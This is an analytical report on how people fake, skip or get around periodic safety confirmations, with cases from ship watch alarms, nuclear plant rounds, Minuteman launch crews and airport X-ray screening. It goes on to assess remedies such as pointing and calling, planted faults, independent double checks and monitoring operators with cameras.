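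Some engineering requirements call for more tests than any person could do. Hutter quotes a manufacturer's summary of a standard on machine controls, which requires at least 100 tests of one type of circuit for each time the safety function has to act. If workers open a door ten times a shift, that makes 1,000 tests a shift. Only an automatic self-test can run that often, and many newer interlocks have one. Where people still test by hand, they may have to bypass the interlock or imitate the dangerous act, for example by opening a guard while the machine is running. If the incentive analysis is right, people will skip such a test because it is unpleasant, stops production and hardly ever finds anything.

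Emergency systems in process plants have the same weakness, and records can show tests as complete when they weren't. When BP was restarting a unit at its Texas City refinery in March 2005, the procedure required technicians to check the alarms and instruments first. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a supervisor stopped the checks for lack of time, but that a supervisor had initialed the start-up procedure to show they were complete. Operators then overfilled a tower, and one of its high-level alarms failed to sound. The resulting explosion killed 15 people. The checks were meant to find faults like this, though a full test might not have caught this one.

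### The watch alarm on a ship's bridge

Ships carry bridge watch alarms, which are much more like the train driver's device. A single officer often keeps watch on the bridge at night while an autopilot steers. If that officer falls asleep, the ship keeps going, sometimes until it runs aground. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a performance standard for these alarms in 2002. It later made them compulsory, from July 2011 for new ships of 150 gross tonnage or more, and in stages for existing ones.

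The master sets the alarm's interval to between 3 and 12 minutes. When the interval runs out, a light comes on, and the officer has 15 seconds to press a reset button. If the officer doesn't press it, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, a second alarm sounds in the cabin of the master or a back-up officer. If no one has reset the system after a further 90 seconds, a third alarm calls other crew members. Larger ships may allow up to three minutes for this last step, so that the back-up officer has time to reach the bridge.

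At the watch alarm's longest setting, if an officer collapses just after a reset, the ship is unattended for twelve and a half minutes before anyone outside the bridge is alerted. At 15 knots the ship travels about three nautical miles in that time. The shortest setting reduces the distance to less than one nautical mile, but requires 80 resets in a four-hour watch instead of 20.

The standard is designed to prevent some ways of cheating. Holding the button down doesn't extend the interval, so the trick that worked on the old dead-man's handle fails here. The officer can reset the alarm only from places on the bridge with a proper lookout. Only the master should have access to the controls that switch the alarm off or change the interval.

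Accident reports show that ships' officers have simply left the watch alarm off. The general cargo ship *Danio* ran aground on the Farne Islands, off north-east England, in March 2013 after the chief officer fell asleep alone on the bridge. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the watch alarm was not in use. In October 2017 the *Ruyter* hit Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland, with nobody on the bridge. The master had left during his watch, and the alarm was off. Restricting the off switch to the master offers little protection on a small ship where the master also stands watches. The Bedford jet had the same weakness, because its chief pilot supervised himself.

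The *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground in western Scotland in February 2015 after the officer on watch had been drinking and had stopped paying attention. The compulsory watch alarm was off, but the radar had its own, which sounded every six minutes. Investigators found that the officer had been able to reset the radar alarm without leaving his chair, and he kept doing so while the ship headed for the shore at full speed. The ship was later scrapped. The compulsory alarm, if switched on, might have saved it if the officer had failed to get up and press the button and the second stage had then woken someone else, but he might have managed to press that button too.

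The rest of the crew, including a master asleep in the cabin, can't easily tell when an officer has disabled the watch alarm, because it is quiet both when it is off and when the officer is pressing the button on time. An alarm that gave a signal when disconnected would let them tell the difference.

Some of the switching off had an apparent excuse in the 2002 standard, which included an automatic mode that ran the alarm only while the autopilot was steering. The later rule required the alarm to be on whenever a ship was under way at sea, so in 2014 the IMO advised ships not to use the automatic mode. That mode does not excuse an alarm being off when an officer was alone at night on autopilot, because it would have kept the alarm on.

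Three groundings in five years show that officers leave the watch alarm off, including when they most need it. But thousands of ships carry one, and the reports don't show how many sail with it disabled and arrive safely. Like the train accident reports, they also omit cases where the alarm worked.

### Rounds and fire patrols that nobody made

A nuclear plant operator can hide a skipped inspection with only a signature, as happened at Seabrook in 1992. The practice continued even though US rules already required the information that plants keep for the NRC to be complete and accurate, and since 1991 had allowed the agency to take action against individuals for deliberate misconduct.

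Several of the later cases involve fire watches. When a fire barrier or smoke detector at a nuclear plant is out of order, the plant may have to send someone to check the area, often once an hour, until the repair is made. The person walks the route, usually finds no fire, and signs a sheet. The work is dull, and skipping it is unlikely to have any visible effect.

In 2008 the NRC issued an order to the owner of the San Onofre plant in California over a contract worker who had signed for hourly fire patrols he had not made. His false entries made the patrol sheets look complete from 2001 to 2006. The NRC issued another order in 2016, after an investigation into patrols missed by contract fire watches at Waterford in Louisiana, and another in 2018 over operators at Grand Gulf in Mississippi who had recorded equipment rounds without completing them.

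Many areas on these routes are behind card-key doors, so investigators can check the sheets against the door records, as at Seabrook. The comparison is weaker if people sometimes follow a colleague through a door, because an honest inspector may then have no record of entering. Plants installed these doors for security, and the records could sit in a computer for years without anyone comparing them with the logs, like the recordings on the Bedford jet.

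People who defeat interlocks and people who sign for inspections they haven't done both save time at once, are unlikely to cause harm on any one day, and may well have colleagues who know. An inspector can find a dummy key left in a switch, but a false signature looks like a true one, and an inspector who arrives the next day can't see whether anyone walked the route.

### The Peach Bottom shutdown

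On 31 March 1987, after a tip-off, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One of its two reactors was running and the other was already out of service for refuelling. According to the order, control-room staff, including licensed operators and shift supervisors, had at times slept or been otherwise inattentive over at least five months, especially on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. The NRC later reported that people had also played video games and read magazines on duty.

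The regulator had never before closed a plant because of how its operators behaved. In 1988 it proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators smaller amounts. The reactor that had been running when the plant was closed did not restart until 1989.

The reactor's behaviour had not revealed that the operators were sleeping. A large reactor at steady power needs little intervention, and alarms sound if something drifts out of range, so a shift could doze through much of the night and hand over a plant in good order. The supervisors, whose job was to notice, contributed to the problem. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the site but learned about the sleeping from someone else.

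Twenty years later, Peach Bottom was another example of how hard this is to detect from outside. In March 2007 the NRC received an allegation that security guards were sleeping on duty there and passed it to Exelon, which by then ran the plant. Exelon investigated and found no evidence. In September a television station obtained a video, secretly filmed by one of the guards, of colleagues asleep in the room where they waited between patrols.

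### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

We can't tell from the published cases what share of signed inspections never took place, because the number of cases depends as much on how hard people look as on how often people sign for inspections they haven't done.

Suppose a group of plants produces two million signed entries in a year, and reviewers find 20 false ones by comparing entries with door records. If they checked 1% of the entries and caught half of the false ones among them, about 0.2% of all entries were false, or 4,000 in the year. If they checked 10% and caught nine in ten, about 0.011% were false, or some 220. The first estimate is 18 times the second, although both are based on 20 known cases.

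Even this assumes that the reviewers chose entries at random. They often start with an allegation or a person they already suspect, then go through months or years of that person's records. This helps build a case, but it is a poor way to estimate a rate because it finds many false entries by one person and leaves out colleagues whom nobody has accused. Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. A plant that begins to compare its logs with its door records will report more falsification in the first year than ever before, even if most of its staff have started doing their rounds for fear of being caught.

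The existing frequencies for industrial confirmations all have some version of this problem. The interlock surveys asked people for their impressions, the watch-alarm cases come from wrecks, and the nuclear cases come from investigations. The flight recorders described earlier gave better data because they captured every takeoff, whether or not anyone had complained about the pilot. A plant could check its rounds in a similar way by drawing a few hundred signed entries at random each year, from every shift, and comparing each with a record the signer doesn't control.

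## Periodic duties of nuclear launch crews

A nuclear plant operator often walks a round alone and can fake the record without help. The Air Force officers who watch over US land-based nuclear missiles work in pairs, and the Air Force tests them every month. If close supervision can keep people attentive to a repetitive duty for years, it should do so for launch crews.

The crews operate the Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) kept in an unstaffed silo. Each crew of two officers, a commander and a deputy, is responsible for ten silos and works in an underground launch control centre, which they call the capsule. Five capsules and their 50 missiles make up a squadron.

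### Twenty-four hours in the capsule

Wilderman's *Behind Blast Doors* describes a typical Cold War alert at Delta-01, a capsule in South Dakota. The new crew arrived in the morning, counted the launch keys and secret documents with the outgoing crew, checked the switches and signed for ten warheads and two revolvers. After inspecting the capsule and updating the targeting data for the weather, they had little to do. The deputy slept from 7 p.m. to 3 a.m., and the commander from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. One officer therefore kept watch alone for 14 of the 24 hours, often with a television, a novel or a master's course to pass the time.

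Officers stood about 300 of these alerts in a four-year tour. One commander profiled in *In silent alert* (2013) was on his 169th.

The Air Force has changed the crews' shift pattern several times. In the early days both officers had to stay awake, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), an account based mainly on the recollections of a retired chief master sergeant. Two crews alternated 12-hour shifts over three days. In 2007 the Air Force introduced 72-hour shifts for crews of three, but it later returned to 24-hour shifts for crews of two. *New Shift Model for Missileers*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force concluded the benefits of the longer shift did not outweigh the risks.

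Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* (2012) describes a busier shift. Headquarters regularly sends coded messages that crews must interpret, validate and answer, and a squadron commander told the magazine that something significant was usually going on. The magazine visited during the yearly change of launch codes, when crews have much more work than usual. Both descriptions may be accurate for different nights.

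The Air Force requires at least two authorised people for any operation with a nuclear weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act. One officer may still sleep on duty, and locks guard against such acts during that time. The launch keys and the documents for authenticating orders are in a steel box with two combination locks, so neither officer can open it alone. The two launch switches at Delta-01 were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*.

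The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both officers to be awake if the box is unlocked with the documents inside, if a tamper seal is in doubt, if the capsule's blast door is unsecured or, with a few exceptions for senior commanders, if a visitor is present. The rules mostly require a second officer to be awake when a physical barrier is missing.

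### Checks on the missiles and checks on the crew

Most of a crew's repeated duties are tests of the missiles. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes four daily tests. One checks the silo's alarms and message handling, and another uses a test code to step the missile's arming device to just short of armed. A third reads back the target, and the last confirms that a command to prevent a launch will work. Once a month, the crew tests the missile's steering.

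In these readiness checks, an officer starts the test and the missile returns the result, usually within 40 seconds. If the officer forgets, a check is missed, but inattention cannot make a broken missile pass.

Inspecting the tamper seals is a periodic confirmation because the officers' word is the only evidence that they looked. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required an inspection at every crew changeover. The current rules also require one every 24 hours if there has been no changeover. The added requirement covers crews whose relief is late, which happened twice in a year at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, where crews stayed for 48 hours.

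The 1996 rules also required periodic confirmations above ground. If a silo could no longer be authenticated electronically, guards had to stay there, verify its security at intervals of less than four hours, and report by voice with a code that identified the speaker. They could give the code without having checked anything.

A console upgrade in the 1990s changed what crews do during the daily tests. Before the upgrade, a test made the silo send indications of problems such as a power failure or a warhead alarm, and the officers verified them on displays or printouts. The new console checks the expected indications automatically and shows only exceptions. It probably catches faulty equipment more reliably, but the old test also gave officers daily practice at reading alarms.

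### The hold-off timer

For one of the crew's confirmations, the system acts automatically if the crew doesn't respond. If an attack destroyed the capsules, an aircraft carrying the Airborne Launch Control System could launch the missiles by radio. In peacetime the silos must not accept the aircraft's commands, and a timer helps lock it out.

Air Force rules confirm that this timer exists. The 1996 and 2023 editions both forbid crews to let the "hold-off timer" reach zero without authorisation, but neither gives its length. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2020 that crews must send what is essentially a stand-down order every six hours, and that if they are more than ten minutes late, the missiles start checking for a launch command from an aircraft. The magazine does not name the timer, but its description fits the hold-off timer so well that the two are very probably the same.

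The published accounts give this sequence:

1. While the timer runs, the silo does not accept launch commands from the aircraft.
2. About every six hours, a prompt appears in the capsule. A crew answers it and the countdown starts again.
3. If no answer arrives within ten minutes, the silo switches to a mode in which it listens by radio for the aircraft.
4. Nothing launches at this point. The aircraft's crew would still need a valid, authenticated order and the right codes.

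*Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* supports the third step, stating that the aircraft's control is restricted until the ground crews allow it or a silo loses contact with them and allows it by default.

Some readers of the 2020 article thought America's missiles would launch automatically if their crews died. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* corrected this. It quotes Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, who said that any other capsule can answer the prompt and that no command aircraft are in the air waiting for a missed prompt.

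A train stops if its driver fails to answer the alerter, but if launch crews fail to answer this prompt, the silo becomes open to commands from somebody else. This is because the Air Force wants both the ability to launch its missiles whenever the president orders it and the ability to prevent any other launch. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, calls the first positive control and the second nuclear surety. If silence shut the missiles down, an enemy could disable them by killing their crews. The timer protects positive control but weakens surety somewhat, because crews who are asleep or distracted produce the same silence as crews who are dead.

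The Air Force evidently takes that consequence seriously. If no capsule can keep the aircraft locked out when it isn't authorised to have access, the rules require someone to lock the silo's safety switch by hand or put safety pins in the missile.

Answering this prompt is unlikely to become a reflex the way pressing the SIFA pedal does. An officer who stands eight alerts a month, with four prompts in each, gets about 384 prompts a year. The German train driver described earlier releases the pedal about a thousand times as often. Forgetting seems the more likely failure, and the other capsules protect against that. If each of a squadron's five crews missed one prompt in a hundred, independently of the others, all five would miss the same prompt once in ten billion prompts.

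The real risk must be higher than that, because crews can fail together. Each crew might assume that another will answer, or a single fault might cut them all off. Something like the second happened on 23 October 2010, when 50 missiles at F. E. Warren lost contact with their control centres for about 45 minutes.

Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, reports that the Air Force said the public was never in danger. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer and critic of American launch policy, disagreed in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, pointing out that the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch command.

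Blair's argument depends on a second timer. A launch normally takes votes from two crews. If only one crew votes, the rules require the missile to wait at least 30 minutes so that other crews can notice the vote and cancel it. If no crew cancels it, the missile accepts the command. The outage lasted longer than 30 minutes. Blair called his scenario a remote worst case, and it would also have required someone to have the codes. But he was right that this safeguard works only if crews can see the vote and respond. With one officer asleep in each capsule, the other has to notice the vote.

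### Blast doors left open

In April 2013 at Minot in North Dakota, and in May at Malmstrom in Montana, launch officers deliberately left the capsule's blast door open while one of them slept. The rules required both officers to be awake when the door was open, so that nobody could get in unnoticed. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the Associated Press, reports that the Air Force gave administrative punishments to the commander and deputy of each crew. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who commanded the missile force, said training was not to blame and that some people were "having a problem with discipline".

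A more ordinary reason is that the door takes work to open and close. To open it, an officer has to withdraw the locking pins with a hydraulic hand pump and release the latch with a ratcheting handle. To close it, the officer has to screw the latch tight and pump the pins back out. A crew expecting a meal from the kitchen upstairs can avoid that work, and avoid disturbing the sleeping officer, by leaving the door open. Factory workers defeat interlocks for similar reasons, and like them, the officers probably thought the danger was slight. The NZ Herald notes that an intruder would have had to get past many other layers of security before reaching the door.

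Leaving the door open still undermined the reasoning behind the rule, which was that one officer may sleep because the capsule is sealed. The crew had neither the barrier nor the second waking officer who was supposed to replace it.

Two cases in a year don't show how often crews break the rule. Normally only the two officers see whether the door is open, and both benefit from leaving it open, so the violation comes to light only if a visitor reports it or one of them admits it. Officers told the Associated Press that crews had done the same many more times without being caught. Like the two pilots at Bedford, the officers had nobody else there to object to the shortcut.

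The Air Force has since made the rule more precise. The 1996 edition required both officers to be awake if the door was "open". The current edition requires this unless the pins are extended or the latch is engaged, so just pushing the door shut is no longer enough. The rule is also less work to follow because either fastening is sufficient.

### The Malmstrom exams

In 2012 launch officers had to pass three written exams a month, on launch orders, the weapon system and codes. A score below 90% on certain parts restricted their certification. They also had a monthly simulator session and at least one surprise evaluation a year. In *Nuke Field Vigilance*, a lieutenant at F. E. Warren said that people were scrutinising everything he did.

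In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to a monthly exam, some of them by text message. Investigators had found the messages during an inquiry into illegal drugs. Within two weeks, the number of officers suspected of cheating, or of knowing about it and keeping quiet, rose from 34 to 92, nearly half of the base's launch officers. By the end of March, nine commanders had lost their posts and the head of the missile wing had resigned.

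The launch officers seem to have cheated mainly to get perfect scores, not because they couldn't pass honestly. The Air Force retested officers at all three missile bases within days, and about 95% passed. The inquiry found that commanders had in practice treated a score of 90% as a failure and used perfect scores to decide whom to promote. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said this had created a climate of stress and fear.

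The Air Force responded by marking the exams pass or fail, relying more on the simulator to judge skill, and offering extra pay for missile duty. Pass-or-fail marking removes the reward for a perfect score, which the inquiry identified as the cause of the cheating. It can't reveal whether anyone still cheats, because a pass obtained by copying looks the same as any other.

Even when taken honestly, an exam tests whether an officer knows what to do, not whether the officer is alert at four in the morning. The simulator is closer to the real job, but crews know that someone is watching. Simulator sessions mainly train them for a launch order, which is rare, urgent and hard to miss. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls that his crew in Montana received a message at midnight to prepare to fire. They took out the keys and codes, strapped themselves in and waited for the order, which hundreds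 of hours in simulators had conditioned them to expect. An officer interviewed for the Department of Defense's *Underground Missile Dwellers* said that in a real launch the crew's actions would be "automatic".

This training is good evidence that an awake crew would respond quickly to a launch order, but much weaker evidence that the crew would notice a damaged seal on its two-hundredth inspection.

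In March 2013, inspectors rated launch-crew operations at Minot "marginal", the equivalent of a D, although the wing as a whole passed. The wing's commanders then took 17 officers off duty. After the cheating came to light, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. The reviews, published in November 2014, described a culture of micromanagement in which people fussed over small details while serious equipment problems went unsolved. Adding inspections can therefore make things worse if crews focus on looking perfect for the next one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined how the Pentagon tracks the reviews' recommendations, but that work assesses management, not the crews' attention.

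### The dispute over the zero codes

In 2004 Blair made a more serious accusation, this time against the Air Force's leaders. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had ordered locks that would prevent Minuteman missiles from being launched without a special code. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, disliked anything that might delay a launch and set the code to eight zeros. He said the code stayed that way until 1977, and that the launch checklist required crews to check that no other digit had been dialled in.

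The Air Force denied this in a written answer to Congress, which became public in January 2014. It said that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair stood by his account.

He had direct knowledge, but only of one base and part of the period, since he served as a launch officer there from 1972 to 1974. The Air Force has better access to the records but also an obvious interest in the answer. Both statements may be literally true. If the locks were fitted but not active, crews could have checked that the dials read zero even though no code was needed to enable a missile. Checklists and code records from those years would be much better evidence than either statement.

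If Blair is right, his crews performed their periodic confirmation correctly, but it protected nothing. Their superiors had disabled the lock and written its open setting into the checklist, so an officer who carefully checked all eight dials was confirming that the lock was open. Measuring the crews' attention would not have revealed the problem.

### What the absence of an unauthorised launch shows

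No one is known to have launched a Minuteman without authority in more than sixty years of alerts, which is good evidence that the system as a whole works. An officer who wanted to launch a missile would need a partner, valid codes and normally a second crew, and crews in other capsules could cancel the command. The Air Force also screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, and temporarily removes people from that work for reasons as ordinary as a new medicine or trouble at home.

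The absence of unintended launches is weak evidence that crews pay attention, because an officer who falls asleep doesn't cause a launch. Inattention would matter only if the crew missed another problem, such as a broken seal, an intruder or another crew's unauthorised vote. As at the gas plant, attentive and inattentive crews leave the same record when nothing is wrong.

The layers of protection make the missiles safer, but they make the launch crews' record weaker evidence of whether people keep performing periodic confirmations. If one capsule misses the timer prompt, another can answer it. If all of them miss it, the silo only listens for a radio signal from an aircraft that is probably on the ground. Crews could therefore miss prompts fairly often before anything happened that the public would hear about. A count of how often the first capsule missed a prompt, or answered it only in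 the last few minutes, would be much better evidence of the crews' reliability than the absence of a launch.

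## Ways to make a confirmation show attention

When a missile crew answers the six-hourly prompt, the Air Force learns that somebody in a capsule was awake enough to answer, but not whether that officer had looked at the tamper seals. Designers and managers have tried to get better evidence of attention by requiring an answer that a person can't give without looking, planting faults to see who notices, varying the timing, changing or adding people, and monitoring the operator's eyes and heart.

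### Answers that depend on looking

The British Automatic Warning System (AWS) accepts the same button press whether the signal ahead is yellow or red. McLeod and colleagues mention an experimental version, Pro-Active AWS, in which the driver effectively had to answer with the colour of the approaching signal. They expected this to help because observers in laboratory studies often avoid the usual decline in vigilance if they occasionally get a message that needs a reply.

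A driver can name the signal correctly by guessing, without having seen it. If the system asked at every signal and nine in ten were green, a driver who always answered "green" would be right 90% of the time, and wrong only when the train might need to slow down. The railway would have to score drivers only on the yellow and red signals.

At the gas plant, the operator could type in the four pressures instead of pressing a button. But tank pressure changes slowly, so the operator could often pass by slightly altering last hour's figures. A narrow margin for error would catch more copying but also reject honest misreadings, and every rejection could cause a false stop. The controller also needs its own pressure sensors to check the answers, and with those it can detect an out-of-range tank without the operator. The question is then useful mainly for testing whether the operator is looking.

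Answering a question also takes attention away from the job, since a driver choosing between colours on a panel isn't watching the track. The "cognitive" alerter that the NTSB wanted in 1999 has the same drawback. The first trial of alternatives to the ordinary alerter had four participants, all students, so it can't show whether a driver would still be thinking about the answer after ten years of giving it.

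### Pointing and calling

Japanese workers use a method that needs no equipment, which Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches to care workers in four steps. The worker looks at the object, points at it with an outstretched arm while naming it, draws the hand back to the ear while considering whether everything is really all right, and calls "yoshi!" ("good!") while swinging the hand down.

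The best-known evidence for pointing and calling is a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, which counted how often volunteers pressed the wrong button.

| What the volunteers did before pressing | Wrong presses per 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.38 |
| Called only | 1.00 |
| Pointed only | 0.75 |
| Pointed and called | 0.38 |

Pointing and calling together cut errors by 84%, leaving 16%. Calling alone left 42% and pointing alone left 32%. If the two worked independently, the combination would leave about 13% (0.42 × 0.32), which is close to the actual result. Each therefore seems to add something to the other.

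*Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) appears to report the same experiment. *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) later listed four possible reasons for the effect. Pointing may direct attention to the object, using several senses may make the check more reliable, speaking and moving may keep the brain aroused, and the extra step may prevent a hasty response. At that time, only the explanation about hasty responses had supporting data. An eye-tracking experiment with 16 people has since given some support to the explanation about attention. Participants looked at drug names for longer when they pointed at them, but pointing reduced errors only when there was a single similar name to confuse with the target.

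A supervisor can see and hear whether a worker points and calls, but it is harder to tell whether the worker looked. For the bachelor's thesis *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) recorded separately whether participants pointed, called and turned their faces to the target. Under time pressure, they kept pointing and calling to the end but began to skip looking later in the task. Without time pressure, they became faster but left nothing out.

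Kajita's participants therefore kept the parts that other people notice and dropped the part that finds faults. In a separate experiment, Kajita found that pointing and calling still prevented errors under time pressure, so a hurried version may well be better than nothing.

On building sites, workers may not point and call at all. Hamaguchi (2021), in the master's thesis *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, reports that nobody did it in any of 70 tasks that required it at a site in Osaka. Every worker surveyed there and in Fukushima knew the practice, and about 70% had taken a course. They more often said they skipped it because nobody around them did it, they were in a hurry or the job was short than because it was embarrassing or a nuisance.

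Hamaguchi then ran training sessions and taught managers to praise workers who pointed and called and to scold those who didn't. On the Osaka site, Hamaguchi also coached people in person. About six weeks after the training, workers there pointed and called in about 90% of the tasks Hamaguchi watched. About two weeks after the trial ended, the figure was about 60%.

A rate of 60% is still far above zero, but Hamaguchi was both the coach and the observer, and the workers' questionnaires showed no significant change. Hamaguchi watched from inside the site during the trial and from a nearby pavement afterwards, so the 90% rate may be partly because workers could see their coach. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether the rate would settle at 60% or keep falling.

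The New York subway has a longer record, since its conductors adopted pointing in 1996. Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right* cites a spokeswoman who said that trains stopped at the wrong place 57% less often within two years. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that fall came from pointing. The figure also doesn't show whether conductors were still looking ten years later.

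Pointing also doesn't help a worker who forgets the whole check, as TESS acknowledges in *先取喚呼の教育ソフト*, a pamphlet for training software. The railway institute has proposed a separate technique for that problem.

### Planted faults

Airport X-ray screeners look for bombs and guns that almost never appear. Many airports test them with *threat image projection*, software that occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the planted image removed.

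Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The software planted these images in 2.9% of bags. Screeners caught fewer than 90% of the images for the first two and a half years, and the share they caught rose over the whole period.

This is the best evidence in this section that people can keep noticing faults for years, but some of the rise may have come from screeners becoming familiar with the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of them a year, while an average screener saw about 690 planted images a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the effect of familiarity from that of better training, experience or selection.

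Screeners' scores on planted images helped predict whether they would catch real prohibited items. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry such items through security, and screeners caught 79% of them. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching an item, which is the difference between catching 79% and about 85%.

Screeners did better on planted images than on the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone will find 90% of real weapons. One reason may be that some planted images are badly inserted and look fake, so a screener can learn to recognise them without getting better at recognising bombs. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such images could undermine the method. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues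 cite, screeners at an international airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

The tests can also lead people to overlook real dangers. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that nothing was planted. An operator at the gas plant could similarly dismiss real high pressure as another test.

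Airports also hope that planted images make screeners better at finding real threats, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. The airport data can't show whether they do, because every screener saw planted images. Laboratory experiments published in 2007 by Jeremy Wolfe's group give the idea some support. Most attempts to remove the effect of rarity failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped observers keep a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. The experiments don't show how often a screener would need this practice over a career.

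Judging one person takes many planted tests. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. For decisions about individuals, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. If the gas plant faked a reading at 1% of its hourly prompts, it would run about 88 tests a year. With five operators, each would get about 18 of those and need more than five years to reach 100.

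### Irregular prompts, varied prompts and shorter watches

With hourly prompts, an operator at the gas plant who presses the button at three o'clock can leave until ten past four. If prompts instead arrived at random, once an hour on average, with the same ten-minute deadline, an operator who left for half an hour would have about a 28% chance of missing a deadline.

Random timing would also stop people from answering ahead of the prompt, as German train drivers do, as long as early answers don't count. But people can still answer by reflex if they keep a finger on the button, like the Italian drivers. Unpredictable prompts also interrupt other work and may worsen performance by removing rests, as in Scerbo's laboratory experiments. Months of irregular prompts might have a different effect.

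In the security-warning experiment, changing a prompt's appearance slowed the decline, but the experiment lasted only three weeks, too short to show whether the advantage would last a year. Changing the appearance also wouldn't help with a prompt like the gas plant's lamp, which doesn't show what the operator has to check.

Shorter watches reduce the decline within a shift. The screeners Buser and colleagues studied rotated between the X-ray screen and three other positions about every 20 minutes. Much of the usual decline happens sooner than that, but changing tasks may prevent further decline. The study didn't compare turns of different lengths, so its data can't show how much the rotation helped.

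Rotation would help the gas plant's operator less, since the operator spends perhaps a minute an hour on the check rather than watching continuously. It also does little to reduce habituation that has built up over weeks. Every handover takes time and makes it possible for the check to be missed, because each person may assume the other has done it.

### A second person

If two people each miss 20% of faults and check independently, together they miss 4%. But if the second person trusts the first and skips half the checks, together they miss 12%. The benefit of a second check therefore depends heavily on what the second person knows about the first.

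Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*, tested this at the Railway Technical Research Institute. Students searched screens of 160 Japanese characters for four target characters and clicked each one they found. The same student or a different one then searched the screens again, with the first set of marks visible or hidden. A target counted as missed only if it was missed in both searches.

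Among the 183 students in the analysis, every form of double check left fewer misses than a single check. The weakest form was one student checking twice with the marks from the first check visible, and these students also rushed the second check. When the marks were hidden, one student checking twice did about as well as two students.

This suggests a simple remedy for a lone operator, which is to hide the first result before the second check. Doing so adds work, though, because somebody has to erase the chalk marks or provide a second form and then compare the two results. The students were also strangers who took part in only one session. Masuda and colleagues point out that coworkers who trust each other too much may make less effort, but left that question for later work.

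Adding more people can make checking less effective. In an earlier experiment that Masuda and colleagues describe, people checked the addresses on envelopes, and groups of three or more caught a smaller share of errors than groups of two. In another task, each person checked something different, and larger groups caught more. People tend to make less effort when others are doing the same job, which psychologists call *social loafing*.

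In practice, double checks are often not independent. On some railway checklists, the boxes for the first and second check are next to each other. In railway workshops, people checking bolts can see chalk marks from earlier checks.

The same thing happens with medicines. Researchers led by Johanna Westbrook watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) got an independent one. For more than 90%, a second nurse checked after the first had shared information that could influence the result. Among doses that required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors, but 36 independent checks were probably too few to show whether independence helps.

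Nurses may also skip the first check. In *The Impact of Multiple Issues Related to Injection Practice Implementation*, Matsushita and Kobayashi recreated everyday injection work with 27 nurses. The nurses did necessary safety checks between 20% and 70% of the time when they had no competing tasks, and less often when they did.

A second signature makes a false record harder to produce, because two people have to take part. But two people who always work together may agree on a shortcut, as at Bedford and in the missile capsules.

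### Monitoring the operator directly

Cameras and body sensors can monitor people for signs of drowsiness between prompts as well as when one is due. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems on nine passenger-train engineers in the Federal Railroad Administration's simulator. One was a camera above the control panel, and the other was a pair of eye-tracking glasses, which five of the engineers also wore. To make the engineers tired and inattentive, the researchers used two night-time runs of about two hours each, with little to do.

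The camera tracked most engineers' heads well for at least 95% of the session, but once it lost an engineer's face for nearly four and a half minutes. It tracked every engineer's pupils poorly for more than half the session. It also recorded 64 periods of more than ten seconds in which an engineer seemed not to be looking ahead, but the researchers couldn't tell how many were real. The glasses registered one engineer's eyes as closed for more than three minutes, but the video showed that this was a false alarm, probably because the glasses had moved.

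Tired engineers are more likely to stand up and move about to keep themselves awake, and the camera lost their faces when they did. It couldn't distinguish this from an engineer who had collapsed out of view. The designer therefore still has to choose whether the system ignores a missing face, which may mean missing a collapse, or applies the brakes, which may stop the train because somebody stood up to stretch.

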